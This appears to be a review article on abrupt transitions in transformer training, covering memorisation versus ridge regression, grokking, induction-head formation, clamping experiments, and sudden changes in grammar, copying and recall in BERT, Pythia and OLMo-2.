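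The main change from the theory's task was that the hidden rules came from a fixed list of $M$ rules. There are then two good ways to make predictions. The general method is *ridge regression*, which is least-squares regression with a pull towards zero to allow for noise. It works for new rules as well as for those on the list. The other method is to memorise the list and average its rules, giving each rule $w_m$ a weight according to how well it fits the examples in the prompt:

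$$\text{weight}_m \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_j (y_j - w_m \cdot x_j)^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2 = 0.125$ is the variance of the noise. If there are two rules, with total squared errors of 0.5 and 1.5 on the examples, the first gets 98% of the weight. This method gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, but it does badly on rules not on the list.

Carroll and colleagues varied $M$ from 1 to 32,768 and also trained with an unlimited supply of rules, showing one run for each setting. They compared each transformer's predictions with those of the two methods throughout training. With very few rules, the transformer went straight to memorising. With 362 or more, it approached ridge regression and stayed close to it. With 16 to 128, it first approached ridge regression and then moved towards the memorised list, while its error on new rules fell and later rose.

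The early solution is simple and general, which agrees with the prediction about stopping early. The rest fits the idealised model less well. In that model, each drop adds a direction and leaves the earlier ones in place, so the average error on new rules never rises, whereas the transformer loses some of an ability it had already acquired. Its behaviour switches from one whole solution to another. But the evidence comes mainly from the transformer's predictions, so it doesn't establish what happens inside. The weights could still contain the ridge-regression mechanism, with a memorising mechanism now dominating the output.

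Why learn the general method at all if memorising gives a lower loss? Carroll and colleagues suggest that the transformer trades accuracy against complexity, and that the balance shifts during training. They borrow a formula from Bayesian statistics for choosing between a simple solution and a complex one after $n$ samples:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{simple})}{P(\text{complex})} \approx \Delta\lambda \, \ln n - \Delta\ell \, n$$

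$\Delta\ell$ is how much higher the simple solution's loss is, and $\Delta\lambda$ is how much more complex the other solution is. Complexity here means the *local learning coefficient*, which is roughly the number of weights a solution needs. Because $n$ grows faster than $\ln n$, the more complex solution becomes the preferred one once there are enough samples. With a complexity gap of 20 and a loss gap of 0.01, the switch happens at about 20,000 samples. If the loss gap is only 0.001, it happens at about 250,000.

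Adding rules to the list shrinks the loss gap, as the measured losses show, so the general method should last longer. The estimated complexity of the memorising transformers also rises with $M$, and it overtakes that of ridge regression around the values of $M$ where the temporary solution appears.

This explanation has two problems. First, the formula describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent, and Carroll and colleagues treat it only as a qualitative guide. Second, it implies that every transformer with a finite list should eventually memorise it, but those with long lists never did during training. Carroll and colleagues suggest that limited capacity or too little training may be the reason, but leave the question open.

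### Why grokking is not a drop in training loss

Grokking is the opposite change, from memorising to a general method. Carroll and colleagues recount that Power and colleagues described it in 2022 for transformers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, and that Nanda and colleagues identified an addition algorithm inside such a network in 2023. Grokking is easy to confuse with the end of a plateau in the training loss because accuracy on new examples stays low for a long time and then rises.

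Suppose a network has to add two numbers modulo 17. There are 289 possible questions, and it trains repeatedly on the same 100. It can bring the training loss close to zero by storing those 100 answers, while doing no better than chance on the other 189. When it later learns a general method, its accuracy on those 189 jumps, but the training loss can barely fall any further. Grokking, in this sense, is a sudden improvement on new examples long after the training loss has fallen.

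On a plateau of the kind the theory describes, the training loss is still high because the network hasn't yet solved the task even for the examples it trains on. The loss drops later, when the network learns something more. One therefore has to look at the training loss as well as the test results to distinguish such a plateau from memorisation. Gopalani and Hu rule out memorisation by using new sequences at every step. Their task has $16^{16}$ possible inputs, or about $1.8 \cdot 10^{19}$, so training and test loss are practically the same and fall together.

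The distinction is less obvious when a skill matters for only a few of the training examples. In the algebra task of Todd and colleagues, accuracy on questions that copying can't answer stays low and then rises abruptly, which looks like grokking. But the training sequences contain such questions too. After 200 facts, copying can answer about 90% of questions, so the remaining 10% have little effect on the average loss. Before the rise, the model hasn't yet learned to answer these questions, and it hasn't memorised their answers either, because the letters change their meaning with every sequence.

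Grokking is also hard to explain with the trade-off between loss and complexity. If the memorising and general solutions have the same training loss and the general one is simpler, the formula favours the general one from the start, so it doesn't explain why the network memorises first. Carroll and colleagues point out that the formula leaves out smaller terms, which could explain a change towards a simpler solution.

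## Does the formation of induction heads match the predictions?

The formation of induction heads is the best-known sudden change in the training of real language models. Unlike anything in the solvable attention models, it requires heads in two different layers to work together. Induction heads could therefore form late either because copying from earlier text is a weak component that is learned late, as in linear attention, or because the circuit's parts are useless until all of them exist.

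### How two heads copy a pattern

In the sequence A B C A B, the likely next token is C, because C followed B the first time. A first-layer head can't work this out alone. It would have to attend to the C at position 3 because of the B before it, but the key at position 3 contains only information about C itself. Two heads in different layers can do it together:

1. A *previous-token head* in the first layer attends from every position to the one before and copies that token's identity into the current vector.

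2. An induction head in a later layer compares the current token with these copied identities. It attends to the position where they match and raises the probability of the token there.

At the final B, the second head has these positions to choose from:

| Position | Token | Copied previous token | Match with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | no |
| 2 | B | A | no |
| 3 | C | B | yes |
| 4 | A | C | no |
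| 5 | B | A | no |

Such a circuit is hard to read from the weights of larger models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated string of random tokens. When a token recurs, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and makes that token more probable. Because the string is random, a head cannot meet this definition by relying on memorised word pairs. In a model with 13 billion weights, some heads that meet the definition also do more abstract things. For example, one attends to the matching word when a sentence appears in English, French and German.

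Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked the two-head account in a comment published with the paper. In two-layer models, he replaced the previous-token head's attention with an exact version of its supposed pattern. This avoided 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. Replacing the induction head with a simple matching rule avoided only about 65% of the corresponding increase, and another 10% when the rule could also match two tokens in a row. The account is therefore nearly complete for the previous-token head but leaves out part of what the induction head does.

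### What changes during the window

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers with between one and 40 layers through training, with one run per model. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed in the same window of training in which in-context learning improved. Before the window, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 below for the rest of training. More than three quarters of the final gain from context came within the window. The window lay between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the larger models and between 1 and 3 billion in the small ones.

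The small bump is where the loss curve became steeper for a while and then flattened again. One-layer models, which can't form the circuit, had neither the bump nor much in-context learning. They trained on the same schedule, so they also help rule out an outside cause. For example, the learning rate of the small models was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with their window, but the same rise produced no bump in one-layer models.

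The change also shows up in individual predictions. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing names that had already appeared. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then and a head that copies would be expected to predict "Dursley" again.

To test whether the circuit causes the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one head could do the work of two. In these *smeared-key* models, the key at position $j$ becomes a mixture of its own key and the one before:

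$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. When the share is near zero, the key at C describes B, so the model doesn't need a separate previous-token head. One-layer models with smeared keys acquired in-context learning, and the transition came earlier in two-layer models. The change was still abrupt in the one-layer models, even though they no longer needed a circuit spanning two layers. However, they still had to learn $\alpha$, so the experiment doesn't completely supply the first half of the circuit.

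Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from saved snapshots. The strength of the evidence differs with the size of the model:

| Evidence | Models | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Two layers to 13 billion weights | Correlation |
| Smeared keys bring the transition forward or make it possible | One and two layers | A causal effect on when the ability develops |
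| Removing induction heads weakens in-context learning | Small models, up to six layers | A causal effect on the ability once it exists |

In small models without the feed-forward layers that normally sit between attention layers, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with those layers, removing induction heads shows that they contribute to in-context learning, but it is less certain that they account for most of it. There are no removal experiments on the full-scale models.

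The timing in the full-scale models is also coarse, because each has only about 15 snapshots, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. In most of these models, the snapshots near the window fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside the window. Olsson and colleagues also consider the possibility that large models first learn to combine layers in general, and that this produces induction heads along with other mechanisms that improve in-context learning.

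### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied what delays the head's formation, which can't be learned by removing a head from a finished model. They supplied parts of the circuit from the first training step and let the model learn the rest. This method, which they call *clamping*, works on the activations, the numbers a model computes for a given input. For example, a researcher can force a head to attend to the previous token at every position while all other weights train as usual.

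The two-layer attention model had eight heads per layer and learned an artificial task. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The correct output was the label that had followed that character. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so memorising them didn't help. On the plateau, the model divided its probability about equally between the two labels in the prompt, which gives a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and an accuracy of 50%. Then the loss fell almost to zero and the accuracy rose to 99.99%.

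A small calculation shows why Singh and colleagues expected clamping to be informative. Suppose three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ must multiply to 1, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$. Gradient descent changes $a$ in proportion to $bc(1 - abc)$. If all three start at 0.01, the factor $bc$ is 0.0001, and the product takes about 99 units of time to reach one half. With $c$ fixed at 1 from the start, it takes 4.6. With both $b$ and $c$ fixed at 1, it takes 0.7, and the plateau disappears. A part that learns smoothly on its own can therefore produce a plateau when it depends on other untrained parts. Singh and colleagues used vectors instead of single numbers, but the same principle applies.

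In the real network, they kept one second-layer head active and got these results:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention pattern of one previous-token head | The rest | Similar plateau and drop |
| Whole first-layer part | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 |
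| First-layer part and matching | Copying | Smooth, no plateau |
| Copying | First-layer part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 |
| First-layer part and copying | Matching | Almost smooth |

In matching, the induction head finds the right position, and in copying, it turns the label there into the output. Singh and colleagues conclude that the first-layer part, matching and copying interact to produce the drop. Earlier accounts had concentrated on the first two. However, supplying the first-layer part also kept its output separate from the original token information, which makes the remaining task somewhat easier.

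Saved checkpoints would not have shown this. When Singh and colleagues inserted a perfect matching pattern into successive checkpoints of an ordinary run, copying also seemed to appear suddenly. In the calculation above, $a$ stays small for a long time and then rises quickly if all three numbers are trained together, although it would grow smoothly if the other two were already in place. So a mechanism that appears suddenly across checkpoints isn't necessarily hard to learn on its own.

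### Does the drop come from many heads adding up?

All eight second-layer heads in this network eventually attended more to the correct label than to the wrong one, though to different degrees, and their contributions largely added up. The network could reach about 98% accuracy with only the strongest of these heads, or with only the other seven. Removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference, so a researcher who only removed single heads might have concluded that the weaker heads did nothing.

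In their survey, Barez and colleagues interpret this as many heads developing gradually, with their combined effect producing the sharp change. But experiments by Singh and colleagues point to a different cause. When they trained the network with only one second-layer head active, the loss still plateaued and then dropped. This happened with each of the eight heads, although the drops came later than in the full network. Adding heads therefore speeds up learning, but the drop doesn't require the combined effect of many heads.

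Each stage of the circuit, such as matching or copying, develops gradually in isolation. The stages' contributions multiply, since a head with perfect matching and no copying contributes nothing to the output. A product of gradual curves can have a plateau and then a drop, as in the calculation above, whereas a sum of them is usually another gradual curve.

### From single tokens to pairs

A model can also rely on an easier solution before it learns the induction circuit. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* using sequences generated by *Markov chains*, random processes in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before. Every training sequence came from a new chain, usually with two or three symbols, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

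Consider the sequence A B B A B B A B B A. Counting single tokens gives B a probability of 60% to come next. But B followed A on all three earlier occasions, so a model that counts pairs should be more confident. If every set of probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate that token $j$ follows token $i$ is

$$\hat{P}_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is how often $j$ has followed $i$, $N_i$ is how often anything has followed $i$, and $k$ is the number of symbols. Here it gives $(3 + 1)/(3 + 2)$, or 80%. A *statistical induction head* computes something close to this by attending to all the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one.

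Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers that at first gave every symbol the same probability. The models then learned to predict from counts of single tokens in the sequence, stayed near that solution for a while, and switched quickly to using counts of token pairs. After the switch, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

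The networks may stay with single-token counts because the first layer can learn little until the second layer has started to learn. In a simplified linear model, Edelman and colleagues found that the learning signal for the first layer depends on how close the second layer already is to its correct weights, which agrees with the interdependence in the clamping experiments. If the second layer spreads its attention evenly, it makes no difference what the first layer writes into the keys, so the first layer has little to learn from.

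The same analysis predicts that, before the model reaches the solution, its first layer should favour looking back an odd number of tokens, although only looking back one is useful in the end. This is because some chains nearly always alternate (A B A B) and others nearly always repeat (A A A A). In both kinds, the tokens one and three places after an A tend to be the same. The token two places after the A tends to match them only in the repeating chain, and in the alternating chain it tends to be the opposite. Averaged over many chains, odd distances therefore give a useful signal, while the signals from even distances cancel out. Edelman and colleagues also saw this bias in real transformers, which is better evidence for their account than the shape of the loss curve.

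Edelman and colleagues also have evidence that single-token counting itself delays the better solution. When they changed the training chains to make single-token counts uninformative, the transformers learned to count pairs sooner, even when tested on the original kind of chain. With two symbols, for instance, the counts are uninformative if a switch from A to B is as likely as one from B to A. But changing the chains also changes the pairs in the training data, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the simpler solution. They say only that single-token counting may cause the delay, and they point to other theoretical work in which simple partial solutions speed up learning.

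### Stages in a small language model

Artificial sequences leave out most of what a language model learns before it can copy. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention model with about 3 million weights on ordinary text. They divided its training into stages using the *local learning coefficient*, which Carroll and colleagues later used to compare general and memorised solutions to regression problems.

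The coefficient measures how precisely a network's weights must be set to keep its loss low. The weight settings near a solution whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum form a region. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the region is an interval whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. A second weight that affects the loss in the same way raises $\lambda$ to 1, but one that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. With loss $w^4$, the minimum is flatter and $\lambda$ is only 1/4. A higher coefficient therefore indicates a more complex solution. To estimate it in a transformer, Hoogland and colleagues sampled weight settings near a checkpoint and measured how much higher the loss was on average. They did this throughout training,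 although the definition strictly applies only at a minimum.

They placed the boundaries between stages where the estimated coefficient briefly stopped changing, and then looked for changes in the model's predictions and attention heads. Of the five stages, the first four had clear interpretations:

1. The model learned which tokens tend to follow one another.

2. It began to use positions and learned common sequences of several tokens.

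3. The previous-token heads of the induction circuit formed.

4. The induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved.

Runs with other seeds divided in a similar way. The boundaries came from the coefficient, not the heads, so their alignment with changes in the heads is some evidence that the stages are real. But the boundaries are pauses in the complexity of the solution, not plateaus in the loss, and Hoogland and colleagues located them on a logarithmic time axis. Barez and colleagues add that the evidence is largely retrospective, because researchers have matched changes in the coefficient to known events after training and have not yet used the coefficient to predict one.

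### How the five predictions fare

In the artificial tasks, the loss plateaus before it drops, as predicted. In the language models of Olsson and colleagues, the loss is already falling when induction heads form, and it then falls faster for a time. The total loss may hide a plateau in copying performance.

The order in which transformers learn the Markov chains is consistent with stronger components being learned first. With two symbols and very long sequences, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.69 without any statistics, 0.56 with single-token counts and 0.48 with pair counts. The first improvement is larger than the second. However, pair counting also requires two layers, so transformers could learn it later because its circuit is more complicated. The same ambiguity affects language models, since word frequencies and common word pairs help with almost every token and need simpler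 circuits than induction.

The prediction that heads learn one at a time fits the evidence poorly. The circuit needs at least two heads, and Singh and colleagues found three previous-token heads feeding several induction heads. There was some sign of a race, as the head that learned fastest on its own also emerged first and became strongest in the full network. But the other heads went on to learn the same skill, whereas in linear attention, once one head has learned a direction, the remaining heads have little left to learn in that direction.

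One explanation would be that later heads correct the errors of the first, but Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. Other heads tended to do worse on the sequences that the strongest head got wrong, which suggests that these sequences were simply harder. However, the strongest head made most of its copying errors on two of the five labels, and two later heads copied those labels almost perfectly.

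Several properties of the data change when induction heads form, but the experiments that show this don't test the formula from linear attention. In the image task, more kinds of characters delayed the drop by slowing matching, and more labels delayed it by slowing copying. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts delay induction heads. In linear attention, context length hardly affects the growth of a small head and mainly changes the size at which growth stops. Softmax may explain the difference, because an untrained head spreads its attention over all tokens, so the relevant one gets a smaller share in a longer text. Testing the formula would require varying the initial weights and the strength of the component separately.

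*Simpler working solutions.* This prediction is the most successful of the five. On its plateau, the image model has learned to choose a label from the prompt, but not how to pick the correct one. The Markov model uses the statistics of a new sequence but ignores the order of the tokens. Neither solution is a noisy version of the final one, and neither depends on memorised sequences. The language model of Hoogland and colleagues also has a simpler solution before it can copy. It predicts text from common sequences, using statistics stored in its weights rather than the prompt.

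### A weak component, or parts that need each other?

These two explanations overlap, because learning a weak component in linear attention is also delayed by parts that depend on each other, namely a head's key, query and value weights. Both explanations are therefore compatible with a plateau before induction heads form, and with the finding that supplying one part shortens the plateau.

Clamping shows that interdependence is enough to explain the plateau in the image task. When the first-layer part and matching are already in place, copying improves from the start. If copying labels were just a weak component, it should still have been slow to learn.

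But each part can be useful before the others are complete, and it becomes more useful as they improve. Singh and colleagues also supplied imperfect matching patterns, in which some of the head's attention went to the wrong label. Copying then developed more slowly, but still without the usual plateau unless the pattern was very weak.

In ordinary text, the previous-token head is probably useful on its own, because knowing the previous word as well as the current one helps the model predict common three-word phrases. This would explain why the previous-token heads in the language model of Hoogland and colleagues formed a stage earlier than the induction heads. In the image task and the Markov chains, the labels or probabilities change with every sequence, so there are no fixed phrases to learn and the first layer is less useful on its own. These artificial tasks may therefore exaggerate how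 much learning in each layer depends on the other in a language model. If the previous-token head has already formed, the remaining delay should be more like that of the clamped network, which still had a plateau but a much faster drop.

Strength may still matter too. The models of Olsson and colleagues have a vocabulary of $2^{16}$ tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of 11.1. The extra gain from context during the window is small by comparison, about 0.25 at late tokens. The simpler solutions that come first reduce the loss much more, and the results of Edelman and colleagues suggest that such solutions can also delay the circuit's formation. Linear attention has no such delay, because learning one direction doesn't weaken the signal for the others.

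The experiments support one ingredient of saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the slow growth of parts that are multiplied together, but they do not show that a language model passes from one saddle to the next. Barez and colleagues are similarly cautious about this link in realistic transformers. They describe the specialisation of attention heads as a possible case of *symmetry breaking*, in which heads that start out interchangeable take on different roles.

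Clamping a real language model would be a more direct test. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clamped run takes about three times as much compute per iteration as evaluating saved checkpoints, because the model also has to train. It could still take less compute overall if the part under study learns quickly once the others are in place.

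## Which other abilities appear suddenly in language-model training?

Researchers have also reported sudden changes in language models' grammar, copying and recall of facts, and in how the models behave after fine-tuning. The evidence is strongest for grammar, because researchers also prevented the mechanism behind it from forming.

### Grammar in BERT

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is trained to predict the 15% of tokens hidden in a text from the words on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT with three seeds and tested its grammar during training.

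Some of BERT's attention heads each come to specialise in one grammatical relation. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "builds", and another might link "nests" to "ugly". Chen and colleagues picked the best head for each relation and counted how often its strongest attention linked a word to the right partner. They tested the model's behaviour with BLiMP, which has 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

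In every run, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Grammatical attention rose sharply at the start of this drop, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. This change in the model's internal mechanism came before the change in its behaviour, as BLiMP accuracy began its sharp rise only in the second part of the drop. By step 100,000, accuracy averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

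To date each change, Chen and colleagues looked for the point where a curve $f$ accelerates most:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; \big( f(t + \Delta) + f(t - \Delta) - 2 f(t) \big)$$

If accuracy were 52%, 53% and 61% at steps 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000, the value at step 25,000 would be 61 + 52 − 2 × 53 = 7 points, because accuracy rose by 1 point before that step and by 8 after it. Even a smooth curve has a point where this value is largest, so the formula can only be used to date a sudden change, not to show that one happened. The evidence that the changes are sudden is that the curves are steep, and they remain steep when the scores use probabilities instead of counting right answers.

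The attention score covers many grammatical relations, yet it rises almost entirely within one short window, so the heads for different relations must form at roughly the same time. This doesn't fit the prediction that each drop corresponds to one new head, unless the heads formed one after another too quickly for the checkpoints to show.

Chen and colleagues then changed the training objective to control the mechanism:

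$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $\gamma(x_i, x_j)$ is the strongest attention that any head places between two grammatically linked words. A positive $\lambda$ discourages such attention and a negative one encourages it. The averages over three seeds were:

| Grammatical attention | Loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
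|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

With permanent suppression, neither the attention nor the accuracy showed a clear jump. Chen and colleagues conclude that complex grammar depends on this attention structure. The experiment supports a causal role, but the suppressed models still did better than guessing. The penalty also suppresses attention that links the same words for other reasons, such as simple word associations.

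Encouraging grammatical attention made the loss much worse and hardly changed BLiMP accuracy, so more of it isn't necessarily better. Among 25 BERT runs that differed only in seed, those with stronger grammatical attention were no better at grammar. Someone who studied only finished models might therefore have concluded that it was irrelevant.

Suppression also revealed a competing way to lower the loss, which linear attention does not have. At about step 6,000, the suppressed models had an earlier drop in loss as they became better at using distant words. When Chen and colleagues lifted the suppression at step 3,000, grammatical attention formed sooner and more strongly than usual, but the resulting advantage in loss was gone by step 300,000. When they lifted it well after step 6,000, grammatical attention never jumped. Lifting it during the early drop produced the worst models.

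The suppressed models also show that abilities can improve suddenly while the overall loss falls smoothly. Their ability to use contexts of different lengths improved in a series of jumps, starting with the longest contexts.

### Copying, lists and names in Pythia

Because the smaller Pythia models come in ten runs per size, they are useful for dating single abilities. Baherwani and colleagues added three tests to the one with the repeated string of numbers:

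- *Repetition.* After "atten" and "tion" have appeared together once, the model should predict "tion" the next time it reads "atten". This is the standard job of an induction head.
- *Pattern completion.* The model should continue a numbered list with the next number.
- *Indirect object identification.* After "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary".

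They define a run as having an ability if its most probable next token on one particular prompt is correct at the last checkpoint. The *point of emergence* is when this prediction first becomes correct, which they place halfway between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it. They found it by binary search, which halves the range of candidate checkpoints with each test and so needs about eight tests instead of 154. This method assumes that the prediction stays correct once it becomes correct, and they report that this held in practice.

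Repetition appeared early, even in small models. Indirect object identification was much rarer, and most runs about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) lacked it. The change was also large when measured by probability. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a companion article, describes a copying run with 410 million weights in which the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose very quickly to about 0.6.

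To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint and put them into the checkpoint before it. This changed where the chosen heads read from but left the earlier model's weights the same. They replaced the patterns of one head at a time, then of up to 16 of the most effective heads together, which recovered most of the missing probability. In the copying task, one of these heads had switched from nearly uniform attention to the previous token, and another had begun to attend to the token to be copied.

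The earlier model could therefore have solved the task if its heads had read from the right places. This is good evidence that attention was the main thing missing, though Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the test. They also compared the sets of 16 heads chosen for different copying prompts in seven training runs of models with 410 million weights. The sets overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for random sets, but in one run the overlap was barely above chance.

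The timing also differed between prompts within one run. A model could learn to continue one string at one checkpoint and another string later, so its average success over many strings would rise more gradually than its success on any one. A jump on a single prompt is therefore weaker evidence that a general ability arrived suddenly. All of these models have fewer than a billion weights, and the four abilities are elementary. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated abilities in larger models arise in the same way.

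### Why seeds can disagree about the order

Nobody knows exactly which attention patterns a model should learn from ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads on a task with a known solution. The input is 16 random bits, and the model has to produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three fixed input bits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If those three are 1, 0 and 1, the output is 0. Each row of a $16 \times 16$ matrix, the *sparse linear map*, shows which inputs determine one output bit. To solve the task, the model has to learn every row as a sparse attention pattern.

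The loss had long plateaus and sharp drops, and the model learned one row at each drop. In one drop between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads switched from attending roughly uniformly to attending to the right inputs for a single row. This matches the theory's prediction that the model learns one component (here, a row) per drop, but not its prediction that only one head changes.

The plateaus occur partly because finding only some of the relevant inputs doesn't improve the model's predictions. Even a model that has found two of the three can only guess, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When Baherwani and colleagues raised the attention scores of the right inputs from the start, the plateaus vanished. In a harder version with eight relevant inputs per row, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this change, but finished learning in under 1,000 steps with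 it.

Different seeds learned the rows in different orders. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that the data fix the order when components differ in strength and that the initial weights decide ties. The rows are about equally strong because each has three relevant inputs, all the inputs are random, and learning any row lowers the loss at one position from $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to zero. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about components of unequal strength. One could test those by giving some rows more weight in the loss and checking whether every seed learns them first.

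Predicting ordinary text probably also takes many skills that are about equally useful, so the order in which models learn them could differ between runs without contradicting the theory. This might explain some of the scatter in the Pythia models.

The linear map also suggests why larger models learn such skills earlier. More heads led to a lower final loss, even when each head was made smaller to keep the total width the same. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one early. But large and small Pythia models differ in many ways besides the number of heads.

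### Recalling facts

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also reports a plateau when models learn to recall facts, which they have to take from their weights instead of copying a string from the prompt. The attention circuits for recall form during this plateau.

Suppose a model has to complete "Velm Dorrick was born in" using what it saw in training. An attention head must carry information about the name to the final word, "in", where the model predicts the city. Without that head, the model can't tell at this position whose birthplace to retrieve, so storing the city is of little use. As with the induction circuit, one part is hard to learn while another is missing.

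### Single words and combinations of words

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, found both sudden and gradual changes in OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. He trained *probes*, simple classifiers meant to distinguish two kinds of sentence using the model's internal vectors. The study used 37 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart, covering the first 36,000 steps of one run.

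| What differs between the sentences | Example | Probe reaches 70% at step | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | betrayed / greeted the woman | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| A word of praise or criticism | excellent / terrible food | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| The moral meaning of the whole | lied to protect / humiliate her brother | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
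| Grammar | handed the finished / handed finished the report | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

Reblitz-Richardson describes the first two changes as step-like and the other two as gradual. He suggests that a model can suddenly learn information carried by single words, but takes longer to learn meanings that depend on several words.

The four changes seem to differ more in speed than in kind. For morally loaded words, the probe's accuracy was 59% at the start, about 75% at step 1,000 and 94% only at step 4,000. The two slower probes took roughly 3,000 to 5,000 steps to rise past 70%. All four changes take up only a small part of the training run, which lasts about 1.9 million steps.

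The order is also hard to interpret, because it matches how well word counts alone separate the sentences. Reblitz-Richardson has better evidence for moral meaning. He trained the probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth, in which the moral difference depended on other words. Its accuracy rose from 55% at the start to 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% at step 9,000, compared with about 60% for a classifier that only counts words. The model seems to combine words into a moral meaning, and this ability develops over several thousand steps.

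Grammar appeared gradually here but suddenly in BERT, partly because of the unit used to measure time. BERT trained on 131,072 tokens per step, so its drop of 10,000 steps covers about 1.3 billion tokens. OLMo-2 1B trained on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so a single gap between checkpoints covers more text than BERT's entire drop, and a rise over 4,000 steps covers more than 8 billion tokens. However, the change in OLMo-2 took fewer updates than the one in BERT.

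The tests also measure different things. BLiMP compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, whereas a probe tests whether a classifier can extract a distinction between sentences, even if the model doesn't use it. Reblitz-Richardson's probes also average the vectors of all the words in a sentence, which discards much of the word order. Grammatical behaviour could therefore jump while the probe's accuracy rises gradually. Sudden changes aren't limited to abilities that depend on single words, since copying and the grammar in BLiMP both depend on several.

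### Order without steps

A model can also learn components in a regular order without plateaus between them. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested the Pythia models on two kinds of artificial text. They generated the first by picking each token at random according to its overall frequency in the training data, and the second by picking each token according to how often it follows the previous one. A model that has learned only token frequencies should do well on the first kind, then do worse once it expects the structure of real text.

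The loss on both kinds of text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000. The low point came earlier for token frequencies than for pairs. Later the loss fell again, probably because the models had learned to pick up the statistics of the artificial text from the prompt. In Pythia-12B, this in-context learning for pairs appeared after step 8,000.

These curves hardly differed between seeds, unlike the times at which Pythia models learn to copy a particular string. We would expect this if strength determines the order of learning, because token frequencies affect almost every prediction, while copying a string of numbers helps with only a few. But Belrose and colleagues report no plateau between learning token frequencies and learning token pairs.

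Belrose and colleagues' explanation for the order doesn't need saddle points either. They write the average loss as a sum of terms, each depending on one statistic of the data. The simplest statistics are averages, followed by relations between two inputs, then three and so on. A term involving $n$ inputs has a factor of $1/n!$, which is 1/2 for pairs and 1/24 for groups of four, so the simpler statistics should usually matter first. They prove that for text these statistics correspond to the frequencies of tokens and token combinations. The argument about order is only heuristic, but it is one more reason not to treat a regular order as evidence for saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

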